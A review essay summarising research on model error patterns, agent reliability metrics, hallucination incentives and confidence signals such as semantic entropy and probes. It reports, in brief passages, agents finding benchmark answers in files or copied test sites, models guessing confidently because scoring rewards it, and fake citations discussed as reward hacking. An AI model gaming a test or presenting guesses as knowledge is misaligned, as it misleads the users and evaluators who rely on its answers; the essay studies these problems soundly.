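People and models can make similar errors when they have to infer a rule from examples. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied errors on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids that illustrate a hidden rule, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. The human answers came from a dataset of more than 1,700 participants, and the model answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

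For each wrong answer, LeGris and colleagues started with a short program that solved the puzzle. A language model proposed small edits to the program, and they kept an edited version only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer. They found such a program for 49% of the human errors and for 52% to 63% of the model errors, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. These errors were close to the correct solution in that changing a few lines of the program could produce them.

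Both people and models tended to oversimplify. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, programs that matched human errors were on average 19% shorter than the correct program. The editing method itself tends to shorten programs, but only by about 5% when LeGris and colleagues applied it to correct answers. Model errors were most simplified when GPT-OSS-120B was set to low effort.

Many of the inferred rules also fitted only part of the evidence. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. About a fifth of the human errors with a matching program came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. The share was about the same for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 40% for Qwen3.5-27B. An analyst or a model could make a similar error with accounts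 by seeing group revenue in the last row of two tables and assuming it is in the last row of a third.

LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether a person or a model had made an error. For errors on the same puzzle, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing. For the two set-ups that were more accurate than people, it was 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing. People still more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step, while models more often added arithmetic that the rule did not need.

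These results don't show that human and model errors are the same in general. About half of the human errors had no matching program, and the classifiers used only coarse features of the rest. LeGris and colleagues also filtered the human answers to favour reasoning errors over execution errors, so the comparison probably leaves out many slips. The two models were not among the strongest available, and the best models now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

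People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean that the puzzles had the same order of difficulty for both. The correlation between model set-ups was 0.49 to 0.82. A reviewer might therefore look for a model's errors in the wrong places, even when they are errors that a person could make.

Changing a single word in a question can mislead both people and models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday questions to 142 people and 46 models. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, and both groups did well on this question. If the soup is on the table instead, the expected answer is that it gets colder, but both groups often got this wrong. Schneier and Sanders had already conceded that people are sensitive to wording too, since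 the phrasing of an opinion poll can change its results.

Human participants were right 71% of the time. Carelessness did not explain all of their errors, since a second group of 70 people tended to make the same errors when they saw a question again, and some defended their wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but Google's Gemma 4 12B, a much weaker model, matched the human pattern of results more closely than either.

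The stronger models' errors were harder to tell from people's in the grid puzzles but less like people's in the everyday questions. The two findings are compatible because LeGris and colleagues' classifiers compared the form of errors on the same puzzle, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan compared which questions people and models got wrong.

On multiple-choice tests, models often choose the same wrong answers as students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models with students on 3,202 questions, each with three wrong options. When a model erred, it picked the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. The models were small or medium-sized and dated from 2024. Test writers often design wrong options around common misunderstandings, which makes human-like errors more likely than on open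 questions.

### What people infer from a model's successes

Where a model makes errors matters because people decide which tasks to give it after seeing only a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate.

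For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's confidence that it would get the other right, so they did not treat every success as a sign of general ability. They generalised when the questions seemed related, which could mislead them. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match but failed on an almost identical question. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

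A better model can make more errors in use, because people may trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model can answer every question the first can. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, including single-variable calculus, while nobody would give the first model calculus problems.

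Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models. They trained a small program to predict how people would generalise and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but came last when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for a user who needs to be 99% sure. The gap was small (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the others 0.381 to 0.392) and all eight models are now old, so the result is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is today.

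People seem to be better at predicting other people than at predicting models. In a smaller experiment on school chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues mixed human and model answers without labelling them. Participants' predictions were more accurate when the answers came from a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), as summarised in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), found that people assume what is hard for humans is also hard for a model. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

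A recent experiment found little sign that AI errors on easy tasks shake people's trust more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were in the simplest diagrams for some participants and in the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

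The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents when the errors were in easy diagrams and 25 when they were in hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is clear, just as they rely on calculators that can multiply but not talk. Errors that all fall on the simplest diagrams are fairly easy to notice, but the errors in a set of contracts may follow no pattern that a user can see.

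Many inferences people make about a model would be sensible if made about a colleague. A junior lawyer who can explain what a most-favoured-nation clause is will probably recognise one in a contract. In Waisberg's test, GPT-4o explained the clause correctly but missed it in a contract.

### Which premises hold, and for which tasks

The premise about fatigue holds for all these tasks, although reasoning effort and document length can affect a model's accuracy. The premise about admitted ignorance holds for the word puzzles and for the older models that Zhou and colleagues tested, though the difference is only one of degree. People also stood by wrong answers to the everyday questions.

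In general knowledge and word puzzles, models make more errors on what people find hard. In the grid puzzles, the relation between model errors and human difficulty was weak. None of these tasks would have allowed a reviewer to safely skip everything that people find easy. Model errors also cluster in quiz questions and contracts, though the clusters may be in places where a human reviewer would not expect them.

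None of the direct comparisons between people and models used contracts or company accounts, so it is uncertain how far they apply to such work. They suggest that checks designed for human work are less useful for a model's work if they assume human patterns of error. A reviewer who reads only the difficult clauses, or only the points marked as doubtful, makes that assumption and will miss more of a model's errors. Recalculating every total in a set of accounts will reveal a wrong total whatever caused it, just as counting the instruments after an operation will reveal a missing one whatever the reason it was left behind.

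## Errors that vary between runs and errors that repeat

The easiest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same question again. When GPT-4o missed the most-favoured-nation clause, a second attempt found it. But if a model misreads a table the same way on every run, asking again does harm, because two matching wrong answers look more trustworthy than one.

A varying error may disappear when the same model is asked the same question again, while a repeating error comes back each time. Many errors fall in between, such as a wrong notice period that appears in seven runs out of ten, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared a model's temperature-zero answer with 15 more answers sampled with some randomness. It called an error "self-consistent" only if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. An error in 15 of the 16 counted as inconsistent,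 even though someone who asked twice would probably have seen it both times.

### Bias and variance

A measure that runs from one extreme to the other avoids drawing such a line. Statisticians have long split the error of a prediction into two parts. Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how widely single predictions scatter around their average. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high has bias, and one that gives a different weight each time has variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models by running the same questions many times. They used two formulas:

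error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The second formula gives the share of a model's error that comes from variance. At 0, all of the model's errors are consistent, and at 1, all of them are inconsistent.

Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions about contracts, and both are right 90% of the time. Model A always gets the same ten questions wrong, while Model B gets each question wrong one time in ten. We can score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and measure error as the squared distance from 1.

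On each of its ten bad questions, Model A's average answer is 0, so the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0. Its total error is 10, all from bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. Model B's average answer to every question is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its total error over 100 questions is also 10, but 9 of that comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

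For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version that replaces squared distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Bias is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the average divergence between that average answer and the answers from single runs. The average answer is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result. They found similar patterns with squared distance.

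### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave, for example when someone wants to shut it down. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the science and general knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so some of the variance there comes from the changes in the prompt.

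Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Question difficulty might explain this, because models reason longer on harder questions. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were more scattered. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the scatter. Short arguments may be able to support only one answer to a question, while long arguments can support several. Longer runs would then spread over more answers whichever model produced them.

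Setting a model to reason more, by contrast, improved accuracy, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who turns up the reasoning setting therefore has no reason to expect more erratic errors. Long and short runs were about equally accurate, so an unusually long run isn't a sign of a wrong answer.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on general knowledge questions in every difficulty group. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' remaining error. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or grew because bias shrank faster than variance, although Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy.

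### Objections to the measure

Hägele and colleagues wanted to predict how very capable AI systems will fail. They conclude that the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes both this inference and the findings on model size. It points out that Google's Gemma 3 models became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions. It also objects that an almost perfect model can have high error-incoherence if what little error remains is mostly variance, and that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

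Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, replied that the ratio is meant to be separate from the overall error rate. He said that its relation with model size is complex, but that its relation with task length is "extremely robust", and that trends measured in small systems often hold in much larger ones. Another member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety. The experiments can't settle how future systems will fail. For someone deciding whether to rerun a question, the objection's more useful point is that the ratio has to be read together with the error rate.

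*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a problem with the Kullback–Leibler version. When each run gives a single definite answer, the geometric average puts almost all its weight on the most common one. If that answer is right, the bias is close to zero and the formula counts nearly all the error as variance. A model that errs in 1 of 100 runs and a model that errs in 40 of 100 would both score about 1 on that question. Some of the reported incoherence may therefore show only that the right answer was the most common one.

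The same study uses four simpler measures instead. One is entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread. The other three are easy to work out for Model B, which fails any question one time in ten:

- **Flip rate**, how often a run differs from the model's most common answer: 10%.
- **Self-disagreement**, how often two runs of a question disagree: 18%.
- **Lapse rate**, how often the model misses a question it usually gets right: 10%.

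Model A, which always fails the same ten questions, would score zero on all four measures. A low score therefore shows that a model is consistent, but it may still make the same errors in every run.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in agents as one of their four dimensions of reliability. They divided the dimensions into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
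|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take the actions in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data format, and rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

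Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that may require browsing the web or working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times.

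The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. Model A always succeeds on 90 tasks and always fails on the other ten, so its score is 1. Model B succeeds in 90% of runs on every task, so its score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

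(With only five runs per task, Model B's measured score would average about 0.71, because all five runs often succeed. An early preprint of the study also used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so its consistency scores aren't comparable with the later ones.)

One can also count the tasks on which every run succeeds, and Pan and colleagues recommend reporting this number. The table compares the two models.

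| | Model A: always fails the same tenth | Model B: fails any task one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 90% | 59% |

Real agents can also look equally good on their best attempts but differ in how consistently they succeed. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. When a constraint in the task was ambiguous, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each succeeded at least once in three runs on 49.0% of tasks, but GPT-Sol succeeded all three times on 25.5% and GLM-5.3 on 31.3%.

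Outcome consistency also has to be read alongside accuracy. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the study, the least accurate agent succeeds at 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. Much of that score comes from tasks it fails on every run. The metric also records only success or failure, so an agent that invents a different wrong figure on every run scores 1, even though a user who compared its answers would see that something was wrong.

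### Why known failures are easier to manage

Model A is easier to manage once someone knows which ten tasks it fails, and a single test against an answer key reveals them. The firm can then give those ten to a lawyer and use the model for the rest. The same test on Model B would also find about ten failures. On the next run, though, the model would probably get nine of those right and fail about nine other tasks, so the firm would have no fixed list to give the lawyer.

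Inconsistent answers can also be unfair. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times and refuses it twice. Customers in identical circumstances would get different treatment, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

The advantage of errors that repeat is smaller in contract work, because most contracts a firm receives are new. A list of ten failures from last year helps only if they have something in common that a reviewer can recognise in advance. For example, the model might miss liability limits whenever they are in a schedule at the back. The list can also go out of date. According to Pan and colleagues, the affected parts need testing again after a change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

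Model A's failures are more dangerous than Model B's until someone finds them, because rerunning Model A would produce the same ten wrong answers. Many of Model B's answers would change if an analyst reran them all.

### What improved over 24 months

Accuracy rose steadily across the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, which were released over about 24 months. Overall reliability, an average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models were better calibrated and generally broke fewer rules. Most models already handled failed tools and changed data formats well. Outcome consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

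The dashboard's results for individual models are similarly uneven. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% for GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. Discrimination improved much more, with AUROC rising from 0.567 (little better than guessing) to 0.720. On GAIA, accuracy rose 24 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the overall consistency score rose only from 0.72 to 0.76.

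Consistency may be improving a little more than this suggests. The four most accurate agents on the dashboard score 0.81 to 0.87 on outcome consistency, while the ten in the middle score 0.55 to 0.73. Consistency must also rise as accuracy approaches 100%, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that agents are still far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

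Rewording remained a problem for some models. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request allows only a few sensible actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can lead an agent to run a different web search. Rerunning a question in different words therefore tests more than rerunning it in the same words, because an error that repeats whenever someone asks for "the notice period" may disappear when a colleague asks how much warning the tenant must give.

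On the airline tasks, every model's most common breach of the rules was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding more than the customer had paid, giving a discount of the wrong value or making an incorrect charge. Most breaches overall were of low or moderate severity, and GPT-5.5 broke no rule on about 94% of tasks. GPT-4o judged the breaches, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is not a fully reliable judge.

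They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they ran each benchmark with a single agent program, and that other researchers might choose different metrics. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these scores suggest. Some agents had been finding GAIA's answers in a file or on websites that host copies of the test, and the team blocked these routes for the final version.

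In late November 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Fable 5.1, the leaders on Vals AI's financial test. Those models may be more consistent, but their higher accuracy alone doesn't show that they are.

### What each kind of error calls for

Repetition works well against varying errors. If Model B answers each question three times and the user takes the majority answer, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. With five runs, it falls to 0.9%. Model A's error rate stays at 10% however many times it runs. (The figures for Model B assume that an error in one run doesn't make an error in the next more likely.)

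Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on the science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging did not change the bias, but it reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the size of the group, so the average of ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer.

Voting can also make errors more likely. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in six runs out of ten. A single run is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority of five runs is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of several hundred is almost always wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives evidence that this happens on hard questions. It reports Bahuguna's (2026) finding that majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of a set of difficult science problems for one model and on 65.7% for another.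 Voting is therefore safest on questions that the model usually gets right.

Agents' failures are often partly fixed and partly random. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of runs on simulated customer service tasks. On one measure of agreement, pairs of failed runs averaged 0.40, compared with 0.95 for pairs of successful runs, but some agents kept repeating a plan that didn't work. Voting is also impractical for many of an agent's actions, as Hägele and colleagues note, because nobody can reset the world and try again. For example, a vote across five runs can set the size of a refund only if it happens before any run has issued the refund.

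A majority vote works well for a question with one short answer, such as a date or an amount, but poorly for finding omissions. If one run out of five quotes a most-favoured-nation clause and the other four report that there isn't one, a lawyer can look up the quotation and confirm that the majority is wrong. For this kind of search, it makes more sense to collect everything that any run finds and check it against the contract.

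A firm can learn which kind of error it has by recording the errors it catches and running each question that produced one ten more times. If the right answer appears in most runs, repetition would probably have caught the error. If the same wrong answer appears in all ten, more runs would only have made that answer look more reliable. The firm then needs a check that doesn't depend on the same model reading the same page, such as checking that the segments add up to the group total or having a lawyer read the schedule. A different model may also catch the error, though it could make the same one.

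## Warning signs from the model that gave the answer

Language models often guess instead of answering "I don't know" when they have no good basis for an answer, so their users need other checks. A guess may differ from a well-founded answer in ways that a reader can't see but a computer can measure, such as the probabilities of its tokens.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages in a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It can learn the patterns that spelling follows, but birthdays have no such patterns. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

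They prove that pretraining would produce such errors even if the text contained no mistakes. Imagine a test in which a model has to sort valid statements from false ones, with equal numbers of each. Any language model can take this test, because one can count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff. The model's error rate in writing then has a lower limit:

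error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (valid responses / false responses) − δ

The ratio of valid to false responses is small for a birthday, because 364 answers are wrong. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small, the term that measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore also write false ones. In an idealised case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This part of the argument matters most for facts the model recalls from memory, such as a pension rule, and less for a figure in a report the analyst has supplied.

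Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers choose between versions of a model largely by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

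*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

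Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score at a threshold of 0.75 is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At a threshold of 0.9, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should decline.

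To see what such scoring would encourage, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy (from 49% to 42% for GPT-5), so a developer who judged it by accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalty stated, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models. The models also declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have scored higher by declining every question.

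### Replies to the argument

Models may not follow a stated threshold for answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the rule to 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them decline more questions, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one.

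Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow the rule. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered only about 1% of the questions. An extra instruction to keep replies to a few words raised this to over 93%. A lawyer who adds "say so if you are unsure" to a prompt may get more refusals, but the increase doesn't show that the refusals are based on how likely the model is to be right.

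Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. All ten would have scored better on that exam if a simple program had withheld the answers in which they stated too little confidence. Kalai and colleagues, however, found that models declined more often as the threshold rose. The wording of the rule may explain the difference, since wording mattered far more than the threshold in Moon's tests.

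It is also unclear how much of the guessing comes from rewarding it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate their effects by experiment.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the view that incentives explain false answers. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, must always continue the text and has no internal representation of what it knows. If so, changing the rewards would alter the style of its answers but would not help it notice gaps in its knowledge. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate false answers. They report that their own check, which compares each claim with a structured collection of facts, worked perfectly in their tests.

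Part of this objection is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, and GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues likewise say in a summary for OpenAI that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. An outside check works well if someone already has a reliable record of the facts, but a firm with such a record of its contracts would have little need for a model to read them. Researchers can test the claim that models have no usable internal sign of uncertainty by trying to predict a model's errors from its internal state.

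### Signals from a single answer

Researchers have tried several signals, and the table shows what each one requires.

| Signal | Extra work for each answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | The probability of each token |
| Stated confidence | A few more words | Any model |
| P(True), the model's true-or-false verdict on its answer | One more reading of the question, source and answer | The probabilities of "true" and "false" |
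| Self-consistency | Several more runs | Any model |
| Semantic entropy | Several more runs, then grouping the answers by meaning | Any model, in its simplest form |
| Probe | Almost none, after training on answers already marked right or wrong | The model's internal activations |

Wang and colleagues note that providers of commercial models often restrict access to token probabilities and activations. Customers may therefore have to rely on the model's stated confidence and on repeated runs.

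A model already computes token probabilities when it writes an answer. Suppose it answers "7.5" in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.6. The probability of the whole answer is their product, about 0.53. Long answers have low products simply because they have many tokens, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities or take the lowest probability, here 0.6.

Token probabilities measure how likely the wording was, not how likely the statement is to be true. "90 days" and "ninety days" are the same answer, but the answer's probability is split between them. A model that has just written out a faulty calculation may also copy the wrong result into its final line with a probability close to 1.

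Token probabilities can still be useful for short factual answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used these probabilities to train six small open models to decline doubtful questions. It detected no difference between this method and training on answers that someone had marked right or wrong, which cost much more to prepare.

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, because the user only has to ask. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. The gap was at least 47 points for all ten models tested. The questions were exceptionally hard, and confidence can be more informative on routine work, as it was for Claude Sonnet 5 on receipts.

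P(True) comes from a second prompt containing the question, the model's answer, and a request to judge whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has probability 0.6 and "false" has 0.2, with the rest going to other words, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

That 0.75 doesn't mean the answer has a 75% chance of being right. To turn the score into a probability, someone has to compare scores with results on questions whose answers they know, and the conversion may not work on other material. Moon fitted a conversion on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and used it to select answers to PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. At a threshold of 75%, giving the selected answers scored worse than declining every question.

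### Signals from repeated answers

Self-consistency is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. If seven of ten runs give a notice period of 90 days and three give 30 days, the self-consistency of "90 days" is 70%. A program can easily compare dates and amounts, but for answers in prose it needs a way to recognise when different wordings mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy was designed for this. Farquhar and colleagues published a hallucination detector based on it in *Nature* in 2024. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups:

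semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the ten runs produced "90 days" four times, "ninety days" three times and "30 days" three times. Counted as three different strings, the answers have an entropy of 1.09 (using natural logarithms). Grouped by meaning, they have shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.61. If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be zero.

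*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. The method targets confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as answering without enough knowledge and so giving arbitrary or incompatible answers across runs. Semantic entropy therefore misses errors that the model repeats in every run.

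### Probes

A probe may detect errors that repetition can't. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a probe, someone collects answers already marked right or wrong, records the activations behind each one, and trains a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer was marked right or wrong. In its simplest form, the classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

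In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Richard Wang tested probes for detecting confidently wrong answers to financial questions, meaning wrong answers for which the usual signs of confidence are high. The paper is unrelated to the study of legal rules with the same title described earlier. Most of the questions came from FinQA, in which a model reads an excerpt from an American company's filing, finds one to three figures and calculates a change, ratio or share. The others came from TAT-QA, which has shorter questions about tables in annual reports.

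Three small open models answered every question once, writing out their reasoning. A program graded the answers, accepting any number within 2% of the correct one and most differences of scale, such as 0.075 for 7.5%, but not a wrong sign. Wang then had each model answer again eight times, with some randomness, on all the questions it got wrong. To save computing time, Wang reran only a sample of the questions it got right and weighted the results accordingly. An answer counted as confident only if all eight reruns gave the same answer.

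The probe in the table uses activations from two thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the whole written answer. The "best output signal" is whichever measure based on token probabilities or P(True) did best for each model.

| FinQA results | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers: share right | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of answers that were unanimous | 82% | 36% | 72% |
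| Unanimous answers: share wrong | 23% | 15% | about 20% |
| Unanimous answers: AUROC of best output signal | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Unanimous answers: AUROC of probe | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

An analyst who accepted only unanimous answers from Qwen3-8B would have reduced the error rate from 30% to 23%, a small gain for eight extra runs. Agreement was more informative for Llama, the least accurate of the three models. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.82 over all of Llama's FinQA answers, compared with 0.65 for Qwen's. The value of repeated runs therefore depends on the model, and they can be less useful with a more accurate model if it gives the same wrong answers more consistently.

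The probe also did better than the output signals on unanimous answers in TAT-QA. Across both sets of questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.77, against 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output signal. But each model gave at most 74 unanimous wrong answers on TAT-QA, and the difference on that set could be due to chance for two of the three models.

An AUROC of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe can learn from features that have nothing to do with the model's knowledge. As a control, Wang trained one on a copy of Qwen3-8B whose weights were random. This network had learned nothing, yet the probe reached 0.625, presumably because some surface features of the text go with wrong answers. A trained model's probe should therefore be compared with about 0.63 and not with 0.5. Llama's 0.70 is only a little above that. (The control used 800 questions and all kinds of answers, so the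 comparison with unanimous answers is rough.)

A probe that read the activations before the model wrote anything did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 on the unanimous FinQA answers. Much of the signal may therefore reflect how difficult the question is for this model rather than an error in a particular step. Either kind of information helps a reviewer choose what to reread, and either is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that models have no internal sign of uncertainty.

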